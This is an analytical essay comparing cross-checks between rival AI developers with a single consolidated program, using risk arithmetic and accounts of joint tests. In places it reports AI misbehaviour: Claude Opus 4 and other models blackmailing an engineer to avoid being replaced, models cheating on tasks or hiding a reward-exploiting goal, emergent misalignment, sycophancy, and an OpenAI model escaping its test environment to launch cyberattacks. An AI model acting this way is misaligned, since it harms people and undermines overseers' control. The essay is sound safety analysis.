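Most of what OpenAI reported learning about its own models confirmed what it already knew. Anthropic's findings on misuse and sycophancy matched problems that OpenAI was already working on, and o3's good results matched OpenAI's internal tests. The table sorts the main findings by whether the model's developer already knew about them.

| Finding | Did the model's developer already know? |
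|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini help with misuse | Yes, OpenAI was already working on it |
| Most OpenAI models are sycophantic | Yes, OpenAI had withdrawn an update for this reason in April |
| o3 behaves well under pressure | Yes, OpenAI had similar results |
| OpenAI's models in unusual scenarios, such as talk about spirituality | The scenarios were new, but OpenAI took the results as reassurance |
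| Claude refuses many factual questions | Unclear |
| Claude is easier to jailbreak than o3 in some tests | Unclear |
| Opus 4 schemes more when it reasons | Unclear |

OpenAI thus didn't describe any serious fault in its own models that it had learned about from Anthropic, but it did get scenarios that it hadn't thought to test. Anthropic learned from its own tests that a competitor's model could behave better than Claude Opus 4, so it could no longer assume that Claude's faults were unavoidable in a capable model.

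The exercise is weak evidence against the claim that rivals find each other's errors. GPT-4o had been available for more than a year, so millions of users and many outside researchers had already had a chance to find its faults. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 before the reports came out, so the public learned about problems in models that OpenAI was replacing. A rival that tested a model before its release would have more undiscovered faults to find and could still affect the decision to release it.

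### Access that a rival can take away

The two companies were in a dispute about access before they published their results. Wired reported on August 1, 2025, that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's use of Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

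*Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that both companies said OpenAI's loss of access to Claude had nothing to do with the joint tests. TechCrunch reported that a different team at OpenAI had lost its access, and Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety tests. So the dispute doesn't show that Anthropic punished OpenAI for finding faults. But Anthropic decides whether a competitor is testing Claude for safety or studying it to build a better product, and the requests may be very similar in both cases.

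The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had come close to a firmer arrangement earlier that year. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarizes the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding, and each company would have tested the other's models for weaknesses or dangers. Each would have had API access to the models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and both promised not to keep the other's data.

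Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan writes for an investment site and relies on a podcast's account of the original story, so his explanations for the collapse are informed guesses. Neither company had announced a new version of the deal by early December.

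A binding contract would have stopped either company from ending the tests when relations worsened. It would have added less access than one might expect, because any customer can already pay to test a released model. Companies seldom give outsiders what customers can't buy, such as unreleased models, training records and the full text of a model's reasoning. A strict promise not to keep data could have made the tests less useful, since a tester without the old transcripts can't easily check whether a later model has the same fault.

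The proposed agreement's exclusion of unreleased models now looks like a serious gap. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model broke out of its test environment and launched cyberattacks, according to *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach* (Mills, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not released the model. Anthropic therefore could not have tested it under the agreement.

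Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, has proposed something closer to what that case would have required. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, reports that he wants the leading companies to review each other's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. As a first step, he suggested a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Even a review before release might come too late for a model like OpenAI's, which did its damage during testing.

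### Why a developer might refuse

A useful cross-check reveals things that a company would rather keep from its competitors. The tester learns what a model can do, how its safeguards work and where they fail. It also collects the model's answers, which it could use for distillation. Ehsan points out that the company being tested faces these disadvantages immediately, while the benefits are spread across everyone who might have been harmed. A promise not to keep data covers the copied answers, but the tester's staff would still remember what they learned.

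A warning can also create legal trouble. If Anthropic tells OpenAI in writing that a model is dangerous, and OpenAI releases it anyway, anyone harmed has evidence that OpenAI knew. Musk said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". This should make a company more likely to fix a fault it has been told about, but less willing to invite warnings. A rule that applied to every developer would keep the incentive to fix faults and stop companies from avoiding warnings by refusing to take part.

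Competition law is a less certain obstacle. Rivals can generally warn each other about dangers, but an agreement to delay products until a competitor approves them could look like a way to limit competition. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an exemption from that law, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies also plan a joint standards body, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports.

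Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff evidently think the law could still hinder developers from sharing information. Their bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. This list covers the gravest dangers but might not cover a model that leaves failed tests out of its work reports, at least until someone shows that such omissions lead to something worse.

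Commercial pressure adds to the reluctance. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training for safety reasons and acknowledge that this puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

### Faults that spread through publication

Developers also learn about each other's faults by reading published research, without any agreement to share it. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail in a test. The model read a fictional company's email, learned that an engineer was going to replace it, and threatened to reveal his affair. The next month *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, reported tests of a similar scenario on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and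 Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

The scenario was contrived and gave the models few other ways to reach their goals, so these rates don't predict how often a model would blackmail anyone in practice. They show that a developer's discovery about its own model can help find the same fault in everyone else's. Anthropic needed no permission because it tested models that any customer could buy, and it released its code so that other developers could repeat the test. The result fits the earlier evidence that developers miss the same faults, since five companies had trained models with this weakness.

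Researchers outside the leading companies found another fault. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect, traced it to patterns inside the model and found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. Anthropic later found that learning to cheat on programming tasks could cause similar misbehavior.

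The four steps worked in this case, although the people who found the fault did not work for a rival. They had access because OpenAI sells a service that lets customers train its models further, and they published their findings. A consolidated program that offered the same service could have received the same warning. If it kept its models secret, as a government project might, the warning would have to come from its own staff.

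Publishing a fault doesn't guarantee that developers will fix it. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic reported sycophancy in five AI assistants, including two of OpenAI's. They found that people, and the models trained to predict people's preferences, sometimes rated a convincing, flattering answer above a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company began to withdraw it three days later.

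OpenAI's own expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt slightly off", according to the company's later account, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI released the update because users who tried it had responded well. The company also admitted that its pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. A competitor had published the fault and a likely cause 18 months earlier, but neither that publication nor the testers' concerns stopped the release.

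OpenAI could have dismissed a warning from a rival more easily than one from its own testers, unless the rival's warning came with clear evidence. The testers' unease was hard to weigh against favorable numbers. The case for waiting would have been much stronger if Anthropic had sent OpenAI 100 conversations in which the new model praised a terrible idea and the old one did not. Even then, OpenAI would have decided whether to wait. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety practices in September 2026, but that its commitments are voluntary.

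### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers often need a developer's staff to explain its systems or tell them where to look. A dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely staff can do so. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

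OpenAI said an investigation found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and was working with the company at the time. He responded that talking to METR was his job.

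The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that gives outsiders deep access needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and someone can break those rules with good intentions. But the three researchers said in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow may leave an awkward detail out of a conversation with a tester, who won't know it is missing.

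The same problem would be worse in a consolidated program, because a dismissed researcher would have no rival developer to join, and the program could probably invoke secrecy laws that a private company can't.

### When a backup makes people careless

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that a backup can make a system less safe, rather than just failing to improve it. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he considered whether hiring more guards after the September 11 attacks would better protect nuclear facilities, and described three ways it could backfire.

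- Each new guard is another person who might secretly work for the attackers. If one insider can defeat the whole system, adding guards adds risk.
- Guards may pay less attention when they assume that somebody else is watching. Sagan calls this *social shirking*.
- Managers who feel safer may take more risk, for example by running the facility in a way they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. Sagan calls this *overcompensation*.

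All three have counterparts in AI. A tester with access to an unreleased model might leak it or its secrets. If each of five testing teams has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. A developer might test less thoroughly when it expects a competitor to catch what it misses. And a company that has passed a rival's tests might release a more dangerous model, or give it more freedom, because of that result.

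When a cross-check is less effective, a smaller increase in carelessness cancels its benefit. In the example at the start of this section, B's work leads A to repair 13% of the faults that A missed. If A becomes less careful and its miss rate rises from 20% to about 23%, as many faults remain as if B had never been involved. With a full cross-check, in which B tested everything and A fixed whatever B found, A's miss rate could rise much further before the benefit disappeared.

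Sagan identifies possible failures but doesn't show how common they are. There is no good evidence on whether AI developers have tested less because others were checking. Companies that distrust each other may be fairly unlikely to shirk, because none would rely on a competitor to protect its reputation. The risk of shirking should grow as cooperation becomes more formal. If a contract makes Anthropic responsible for testing whether OpenAI's models would help with biological weapons, OpenAI has an obvious reason to assign its own staff to other work.

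Two measures can discourage developers from leaving the work to each other without reducing the number of checks. A developer can finish its own tests and record the results before it sees anyone else's. A regulator can hold the developer fully responsible for a fault even if three outside testers missed it too. Neither measure prevents overcompensation, because a developer that has tested properly may still treat a good outside report as permission to take greater risks.

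### Outside evaluators and a single program

If a rival is useful mainly because it is independent of the developer it tests, a consolidated program could get the same benefit from an independent evaluator. Evaluators also have some advantages over rivals. They have no competing product, so a developer has less reason to fear that they will copy its model, and they can repeat a test on many systems.

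Evaluators have also found faults that developers missed. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that uses a computer on a person's behalf. The center found two security flaws that, combined with an attack on the model, could let someone take control of the computer the agent was using. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

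That is a more impressive result than anything OpenAI said it had learned from Anthropic that summer. However, a security flaw is relatively easy to demonstrate and repair. If the evaluators had reported that the model tended to flatter users, OpenAI would have had to decide how much flattery was too much and then retrain the model without making something else worse. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported gaps in how OpenAI watched the AI agents it uses internally. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

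An evaluator's success depends heavily on what it can see. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams who didn't know the goal then tried to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only question the model through an API, without access to its internal workings or training data.

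Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps, and a fault that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. But the fourth team had roughly the access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025 and would have given each other under the agreement they abandoned. A consolidated program that opened its records to a good evaluator could therefore get a better check than rivals now give each other. Separate developers could also open their records this way, and Anthropic has begun to place outside evaluators inside the company, according to Mills.

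Outside evaluators depend on the organizations they judge, which is an obvious weakness. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have every leading developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. A developer that chooses and pays its own reviewer may prefer one that is easy to please. Reviewing a company's existing tests is also a more limited job than inventing new ones, so a reviewer could approve every test without noticing that one is missing. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

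A single program would make this dependence worse. METR can criticize OpenAI knowing that Anthropic and Google may still want its services, but an evaluator that offended the only program would have nowhere else to work at the frontier. Public funding and a legal right of access could solve much of this, provided that the authority in charge of the program didn't also control the evaluator's budget. The expertise would be harder to replace. Evaluators now hire people who have trained advanced models at one company and can examine another's with some detachment. If one program trained all the advanced models, anyone with recent experience would have gained it there, and might have adopted the program's views on safety too.

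Evaluators of a single program would also have nothing to compare it with, except perhaps foreign models. Gray Swan found that one of Google's models cheated in 8% of runs, which looks bad mainly because an OpenAI model cheated in 0.8%. If Google's had been the only advanced model, an evaluator could have measured the same 8% without anyone knowing that 0.8% was achievable.

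## When a failure at one developer is enough

A rival that finds a fault in another company's model makes that model safer, but the rival also trains its own models, and one of those could be dangerous. Whether an extra developer lowers the total risk therefore depends partly on whether the best or the worst developer determines the outcome.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew this distinction in 1983 for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. In a *best-shot* case, the outcome depends only on the best contribution. If several laboratories look for a vaccine and one finds it, everybody can use it. In a *weakest-link* case, the outcome depends on the worst contribution. If each family on a low island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods.

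In AI safety, a training method that reliably keeps models honest would be a best-shot good if its discoverer shared it and the other developers adopted it. Avoiding a disaster that any one developer could cause is a weakest-link good. Adding developers makes both the discovery and the disaster more likely.

People also behave differently in the two cases. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people relied on each other's contributions most when only the largest one counted, and least when only the smallest one counted. An AI company likewise has a reason to let a rival pay for basic safety research. It has less reason to neglect the safety of its own models, because other companies' caution can't make up for its carelessness. But the people in the experiments weren't competing to sell a product, so AI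 companies may behave differently.

### Four chances of the same disaster

Suppose every developer has a 5% chance of causing a failure that nobody can undo. The figure is only an illustration. A consolidated program with the same risk has a 5% chance of disaster. If there are four developers and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

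With eight developers it is 34%.

For four developers to be as safe as the single program, cross-checks would have to cut each developer's risk by three quarters, to about 1.3%. The table is based on the earlier examples, in which each developer misses 20% of faults, and on the assumption that a developer's risk is proportional to the number of faults left in its system.

| Cross-checks | Each developer's risk | Chance that at least one of four fails |
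|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 18.5% |
| One rival, with the limits on access, reporting and repair assumed earlier | 4.3% | 16.2% |
| One rival tests everything, correlation 0.4 | 2.6% | 10.0% |
| Three rivals test everything, 30% of misses have a shared cause | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| Three rivals test everything, faults vary in difficulty | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| Three rivals test everything, unrelated errors | 0.04% | 0.2% |

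If the checkers' errors are related, the four developers barely match the single program, even when all three rivals test everything and every fault they find is fixed. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's released models are much closer to the second row.

The comparison depends heavily on the 5% figure. If pooled resources let the program halve its risk to 2.5%, each of the four developers would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.6% to match it. If secrecy or complacency doubled the program's risk to 10%, each developer would need to reach only 2.6%. The comparison also depends on how many risky systems each arrangement builds. A program that trained four separate model lines to check each other might take the same four risks as the separate developers. A developer whose models are too weak to cause a disaster adds nothing to the total risk.

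Theft of a dangerous model is another failure that only has to happen once. A reader of Forethought's note on a single Western project illustrated this with invented numbers. Attackers might have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. If they had to divide their efforts among three projects, their chance might be only 33% at each, but they would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Forethought agrees that a single project would be harder to steal from, but thinks it might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. A large enough project could also have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined.

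### How similarity can lower the risk

For two developers with risks p₁ and p₂,

chance that at least one fails = p₁ + p₂ − chance that both fail

When one developer's failure is enough to cause harm, correlation between failures lowers the combined risk. For two developers, this risk is the sum of their individual risks minus the chance that both fail. Correlation raises the chance that both fail, which is bad when they are looking for the same fault but reduces the total here. If each has a 5% risk, the combined risk is 9.8% when their failures are unrelated, 7.9% at a correlation of 0.4, and 5% when they always fail together. For four such developers, the statistical model used earlier for faults of varying difficulty gives 11.3% at a correlation of 0.4, compared with 18.5% for unrelated failures.

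A post on an AI safety forum argues that it is lucky that the leading labs build AI in much the same way. They use the same basic network design, train it on the same internet text and objective, and sell the result as a chatbot. If four labs used four different approaches, any of them could be dangerous enough to cause disaster, whereas if they share one approach, disaster follows only if that one is dangerous enough. Similarity also makes safety research easier, since a technique for examining the inside of one transformer can often work on another.

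The writer worried more about Google DeepMind than about Anthropic or OpenAI, despite thinking it was further behind, because its research was less like the others'. The writer also saw secrecy as a danger because it lets labs' research diverge. This reverses the usual argument for having several developers, since a developer with unusual methods is the most useful for checking the others' work but also adds the most risk of its own.

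The post's argument works only if failures come from what the labs have in common. Gray Swan's cheating rates varied widely among models that share most of the features on the post's list, so some bad behavior evidently depends on details that differ. The shared approach also has to be reasonably safe. Four developers that all use a method with a 20% risk, and always fail together, are slightly more likely to produce at least one failure than four independent developers with a 5% risk each.

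Variety without cross-checks is particularly bad. In the example, four developers with nothing in common have an 18.5% risk if they ignore each other and a 0.2% risk if they check each other completely. Four identical developers have a 5% risk either way, because they all miss the same faults. Similarity here covers two separate correlations, one between the failures of the developers' systems and one between the mistakes of the people and tools that check them. But shared data, methods and safety theories would tend to raise both.

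### The urn and the good apple

The argument for fewer risky attempts led to a debate in the comments under Forethought's note. A reader compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous AI systems, an image the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used for inventions in general. The reader thought a dangerous system would do more harm than a safe one could do good, because people die easily and permanently, threats against a small number of them might be enough to seize control, and engineered pandemics seem easier to start than to stop. If one developer builds a safe system and another builds a dangerous one three months later, the head start may not help much.

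Haste would make each new system more likely to be unsafe, but the argument doesn't depend on haste. The reader wanted a tightly controlled process that uses the safe systems for safety research and builds another only when the odds of it being safe have improved.

One of the note's two authors replied that a single responsible lab might find a way to make very capable systems safe and share it. It might also produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that seeks power, or develop safety practices that companies can afford. Other labs would then have no excuse for saying it couldn't be done. The author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

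The reader gave the three achievements, if they happened, a 75%, 30% and 20% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe. The reader objected that companies would have to give valuable secrets to competitors, and that perhaps fewer than 500 people could verify a proof that a system was safe. The author answered that people often defer to a few experts, for example at a government institute. The author added that strong evidence that models scheme by default would lead every project to search harder for scheming. The reader became somewhat more optimistic about such evidence, but still expected it to be ambiguous.

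Suppose each of four developers has an independent 40% chance of finding a method that makes its systems safe, and any developer without the method causes a disaster. If a developer that finds the method always shares it and the others adopt it in time, only one needs to find it, and the four avoid disaster 87% of the time. If nobody shares, all four must find it themselves, which happens only 2.6% of the time. The four developers do better than a program with a single 40% chance if sharing succeeds more than about 44% of the time. However, a program that funded four separate approaches could reach the same 87% without persuading any company to give away a secret.

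The two sides disagreed less about timing than their metaphors suggest. The author expected the good-apple effect to be much stronger now and for the next few years, but thought this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. If so, it might be best to have several developers while mistakes are survivable and fewer later. That would require merging them at the right moment, which companies with successful products would probably resist.

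The disagreement was partly about what "centralization" means. The reader would apply the word to a government deciding who may train which models and how. Forethought would not, so four developers under very strict licensing might satisfy both sides.

### Whether good systems can contain a bad one

Bengio's network of labs relies partly on well-behaved AI systems to hold back a dangerous one. If those systems could do so reliably, the 18.5% in the example would be the chance of an accident rather than a catastrophe. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defenses able to stop a superintelligence would also protect against people who misuse one, so even a very powerful AI that anyone could download would no longer threaten humanity's survival.

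In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use results from the theory of computation to argue that nobody can guarantee complete control over a sufficiently general AI. They propose containing AI through an "ecosystem" of systems with different goals, which would compete and cooperate so that none could dominate.

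The experiment consisted of ten ethical debates, on subjects such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, each run in two versions. In one, commercial models including ChatGPT debated with a human expert who made provocative arguments. In the other, openly available models debated with two AI contrarians, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama. The debates produced 1,029 comments. Software tracked changes in the meaning, tone and complexity of each model's comments, and counted a large enough change as a shift of opinion.

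The preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) reports that open models shifted often and commercial models seldom did. The open models' comments formed more than twelve groups of similar ideas, compared with at most five for the commercial models. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) concludes that the commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, but that the same rigidity would make them harder to correct if they were already off course.

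This is weak evidence for containment. A debate can show whether one model changes another's opinion, but not whether it could stop the other from attacking a power grid. The influence also ran in the wrong direction, as two of the preprint's open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, strongly agreed with the contrarians, who were instructed to make aggressive or extreme arguments. One version had a human provocateur and the other had two AI ones, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the models.

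The preprint also argues that the chance of all the agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. This is correct if the agents are independent. With four agents and a 5% risk each, the chance that all four turn harmful is about six in a million. But the chance that at least one does is 18.5%, so the smaller figure is reassuring only if one good agent can stop the bad ones.

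There has been one real case of outsiders stopping another company's AI. After the escape from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face detected and contained the agent that had broken into its systems, and OpenAI later confirmed that its own models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had received a warning on June 27, but its staff decided that the test could continue. Hugging Face contained an agent that OpenAI had failed to contain, but the agents also got into other companies' environments, and a more capable AI trying to survive would be harder to stop.

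How far the case generalizes depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and the answer may differ between fields. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes a letter in which the two companies and others wrote that AI was helping defenders fix security weaknesses that had built up over years. They also expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, within months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the balance as an open question but mentions a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

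Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that all the offensive AI systems it examined could carry out at least some actions on their own, compared with 85.7% of the defensive ones. Developers usually limited the defensive systems to low-risk work, such as sorting alerts, because a mistake could damage what they were protecting. A well-behaved AI that waits for human approval might therefore lose to an equally capable one that acts without it.

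Irreversible harm is the hardest to contain. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that defensive AI can limit reversible harms by detecting and responding to attacks, but can reduce irreversible, system-wide harms only by removing dangerous opportunities in advance. Identical AI monitors would also share the same weakness, so variety among developers would matter here too. The model is about finance, but a released pathogen raises the same problem, since detecting it quickly would not undo the deaths it had already caused.

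Threats of retaliation may not help either. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence only works on an opponent that weighs consequences and changes its behavior to avoid punishment. An AI that could copy itself and secure its own computing power might not. Few good options would remain once a rogue AI had spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three: using specialized AI as a weapon against it, shutting down the global internet, and setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses.

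### The unilateralist's curse

Several careful developers can also do something harmful because the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept the secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the design and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

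Their model has N people who each estimate the value V of the same action and act if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is V plus a random error, and F(x) is the chance that the error is below x. If the action is in fact harmful, so that V is negative, the chance that somebody takes it anyway is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person makes the mistake 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one makes it is about 50%, even though all of them want what is best for everyone.

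The formula resembles the one for four developers with a 5% risk each, but the problem is different. The curse arises because people disagree about an action that has the same value whoever takes it, so it would disappear if they all learned the true value. If four developers all knew that each of their systems had a 5% chance of causing a disaster and still went ahead, the combined risk would still be 18.5%. Better information might persuade them not to build the systems, but it wouldn't make the systems safer.

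The unilateralist's curse applies most clearly when several developers hold the same dangerous knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) had separately found weaknesses in cryptography, and each could have published its findings. Both reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of consultation as a first defense, but it works only among those who take part, and the companies noted that labs outside the US also do such research.

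People who can't consult each other can still demand stronger evidence before they act. In a version of the model where harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, each of two people should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1.

A consolidated program would avoid the curse, but a single decision-maker would still go wrong 16% of the time in the example. Four developers who averaged their estimates before acting would go wrong 2.3% of the time if their errors were unrelated, or about 9% at a correlation of 0.4. The program could get some of this benefit by asking several of its own experts, if they felt free to disagree.

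The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse, when any one member of a group can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic one decides. If any AI developer could block a rival's release, the most pessimistic developer would decide, even if none of them used the veto to hurt a competitor.

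## Splitting or pooling the resources for safety work

Two developers could together spend as much on safety as one program twice the size of either. They would fund two searches for faults by people who think differently, instead of one search with twice the money. Which approach finds more faults depends on how much the extra money improves a single search and on whether anyone knows in advance which safety methods are worth funding.

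### What a merger would save

A developer that wants to know how its agents behave at work needs a realistic place to test them, such as an imitation company with fake email, files and customers. Four separate developers each have to build their own, while a single program with the same resources could build one that is far more convincing. This matters because models sometimes behave better when they recognize a test.

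A merged program could do more than twice as much searching for faults as either of two separate developers. Suppose each developer has a safety budget of 100 and spends 40 of it on tools that the other also builds, which leaves each with 60 for finding faults. A merged program would have a budget of 200 and pay the 40 only once, leaving 160 for finding faults, or about 2.7 times as much as either developer had.

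Pooled computing power would also allow larger experiments. Yue and Vance found the cause of the missing capitals by changing the grader's verdicts and retraining their small model. To do the same with one of the most capable models, a company would have to pay for another large training run just to answer a safety question. A program with all the developers' computing power could train several large models that differ only in their graders and see which ones leave failed tests out of their reports.

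The program's investigators could see the training data and the model's internal workings, which the one unsuccessful team in Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment could not. They could also work directly with colleagues who have other expertise. Explaining a misleading work report might take someone who built the grader, someone who can interpret the model's internal activity and a software engineer who notices what the report omits. If these people work for three different companies, confidentiality agreements may keep them from sharing what they know.

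But a merged program would not have to spend its savings on safety. Forethought expects that combining the West's computing power would speed up AGI development, although bureaucracy and a loss of innovation might offset this. Some of the duplication is also useful. When developers each build a simulated company for testing models, a model that recognizes one as a test may still be fooled by another. If a merged program had only one, a flaw in it would affect every test that used it.

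### What developers spend on safety

Nobody outside the companies knows how much there is to pool. In a March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would mean a few hundred people. Any such count depends on who qualifies, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is improving both its safety and the product.

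*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looks at publications instead. Its author collected the titles of the companies' research and had a language model sort them into safety, capabilities and other work. This doesn't measure spending, and it probably overstates safety's share, because companies have more reason to keep quiet about work that makes their models more capable. The author warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because DeepMind's list includes papers that wouldn't have merited a post on the other companies' websites.

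The financial figures don't list safety spending separately. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, divides AI companies' spending into computing power for research, other computing power, staff and everything else. It puts Anthropic's total costs for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If an estimate of safety's share of that spending were off by one percentage point, the estimated safety budget would be off by about $100 million.

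The same page reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year. If safety research kept a constant share of that spending, its computing budget would double every six months. Merging two equal companies would double the budget only once, so the gain would equal about half a year of growth. More capable models also need more testing, which would use up part of either increase.

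A developer may not deliver the resources it promises for safety work. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

Safety practices are better documented than budgets. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with only a C+, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. A merger would put the combined resources under one set of practices. Safety would improve if the strongest developer's practices prevailed, but it could get worse if the weakest developer's did.

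### The break-even point

If two developers each miss 20% of the faults in a system and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, together they miss 10.4% of the faults. A single program with their combined budget would catch more only if doubling the budget cut the miss rate nearly in half, from 20% to below 10.4%.

This comparison is biased against the single program, because two developers have two systems to check. A full cross-check requires four checks, since each company has to check both its own model and its rival's. If each company can afford only one check, it has to split that money between the two models, and a check done with half the money will miss more than 20% of faults. The program can spend both companies' budgets on one system.

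Correcting for this requires an assumption about how the budget affects the miss rate. The simplest is that halving the budget raises the miss rate by the same factor that doubling lowers it. If doubling the budget reduces misses from 20% to 15%, halving it raises them to about 27%. Two half-budget checks with a correlation of 0.4 then jointly miss about 15%, the same as the program. The program therefore needs to cut its miss rate by only a quarter, rather than by nearly half.

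| Error correlation | The program must miss fewer than: each developer checks both systems in full | The program must miss fewer than: each developer splits its budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% (a cut of 80%) | 11.7% (a cut of 42%) |
| 0.4 | 10.4% (a cut of 48%) | 15.0% (a cut of 25%) |
| 0.8 | 16.8% (a cut of 16%) | 18.4% (a cut of 8%) |

The real threshold probably lies between the two columns. A developer that has built a test for its own model can often run it on a rival's for little extra cost, but the test may be poorly suited to finding the rival's weaknesses, as were the old attacks that OpenAI replayed to Claude. The program's advantage also shrinks if it trains several model lines and has to check them all.

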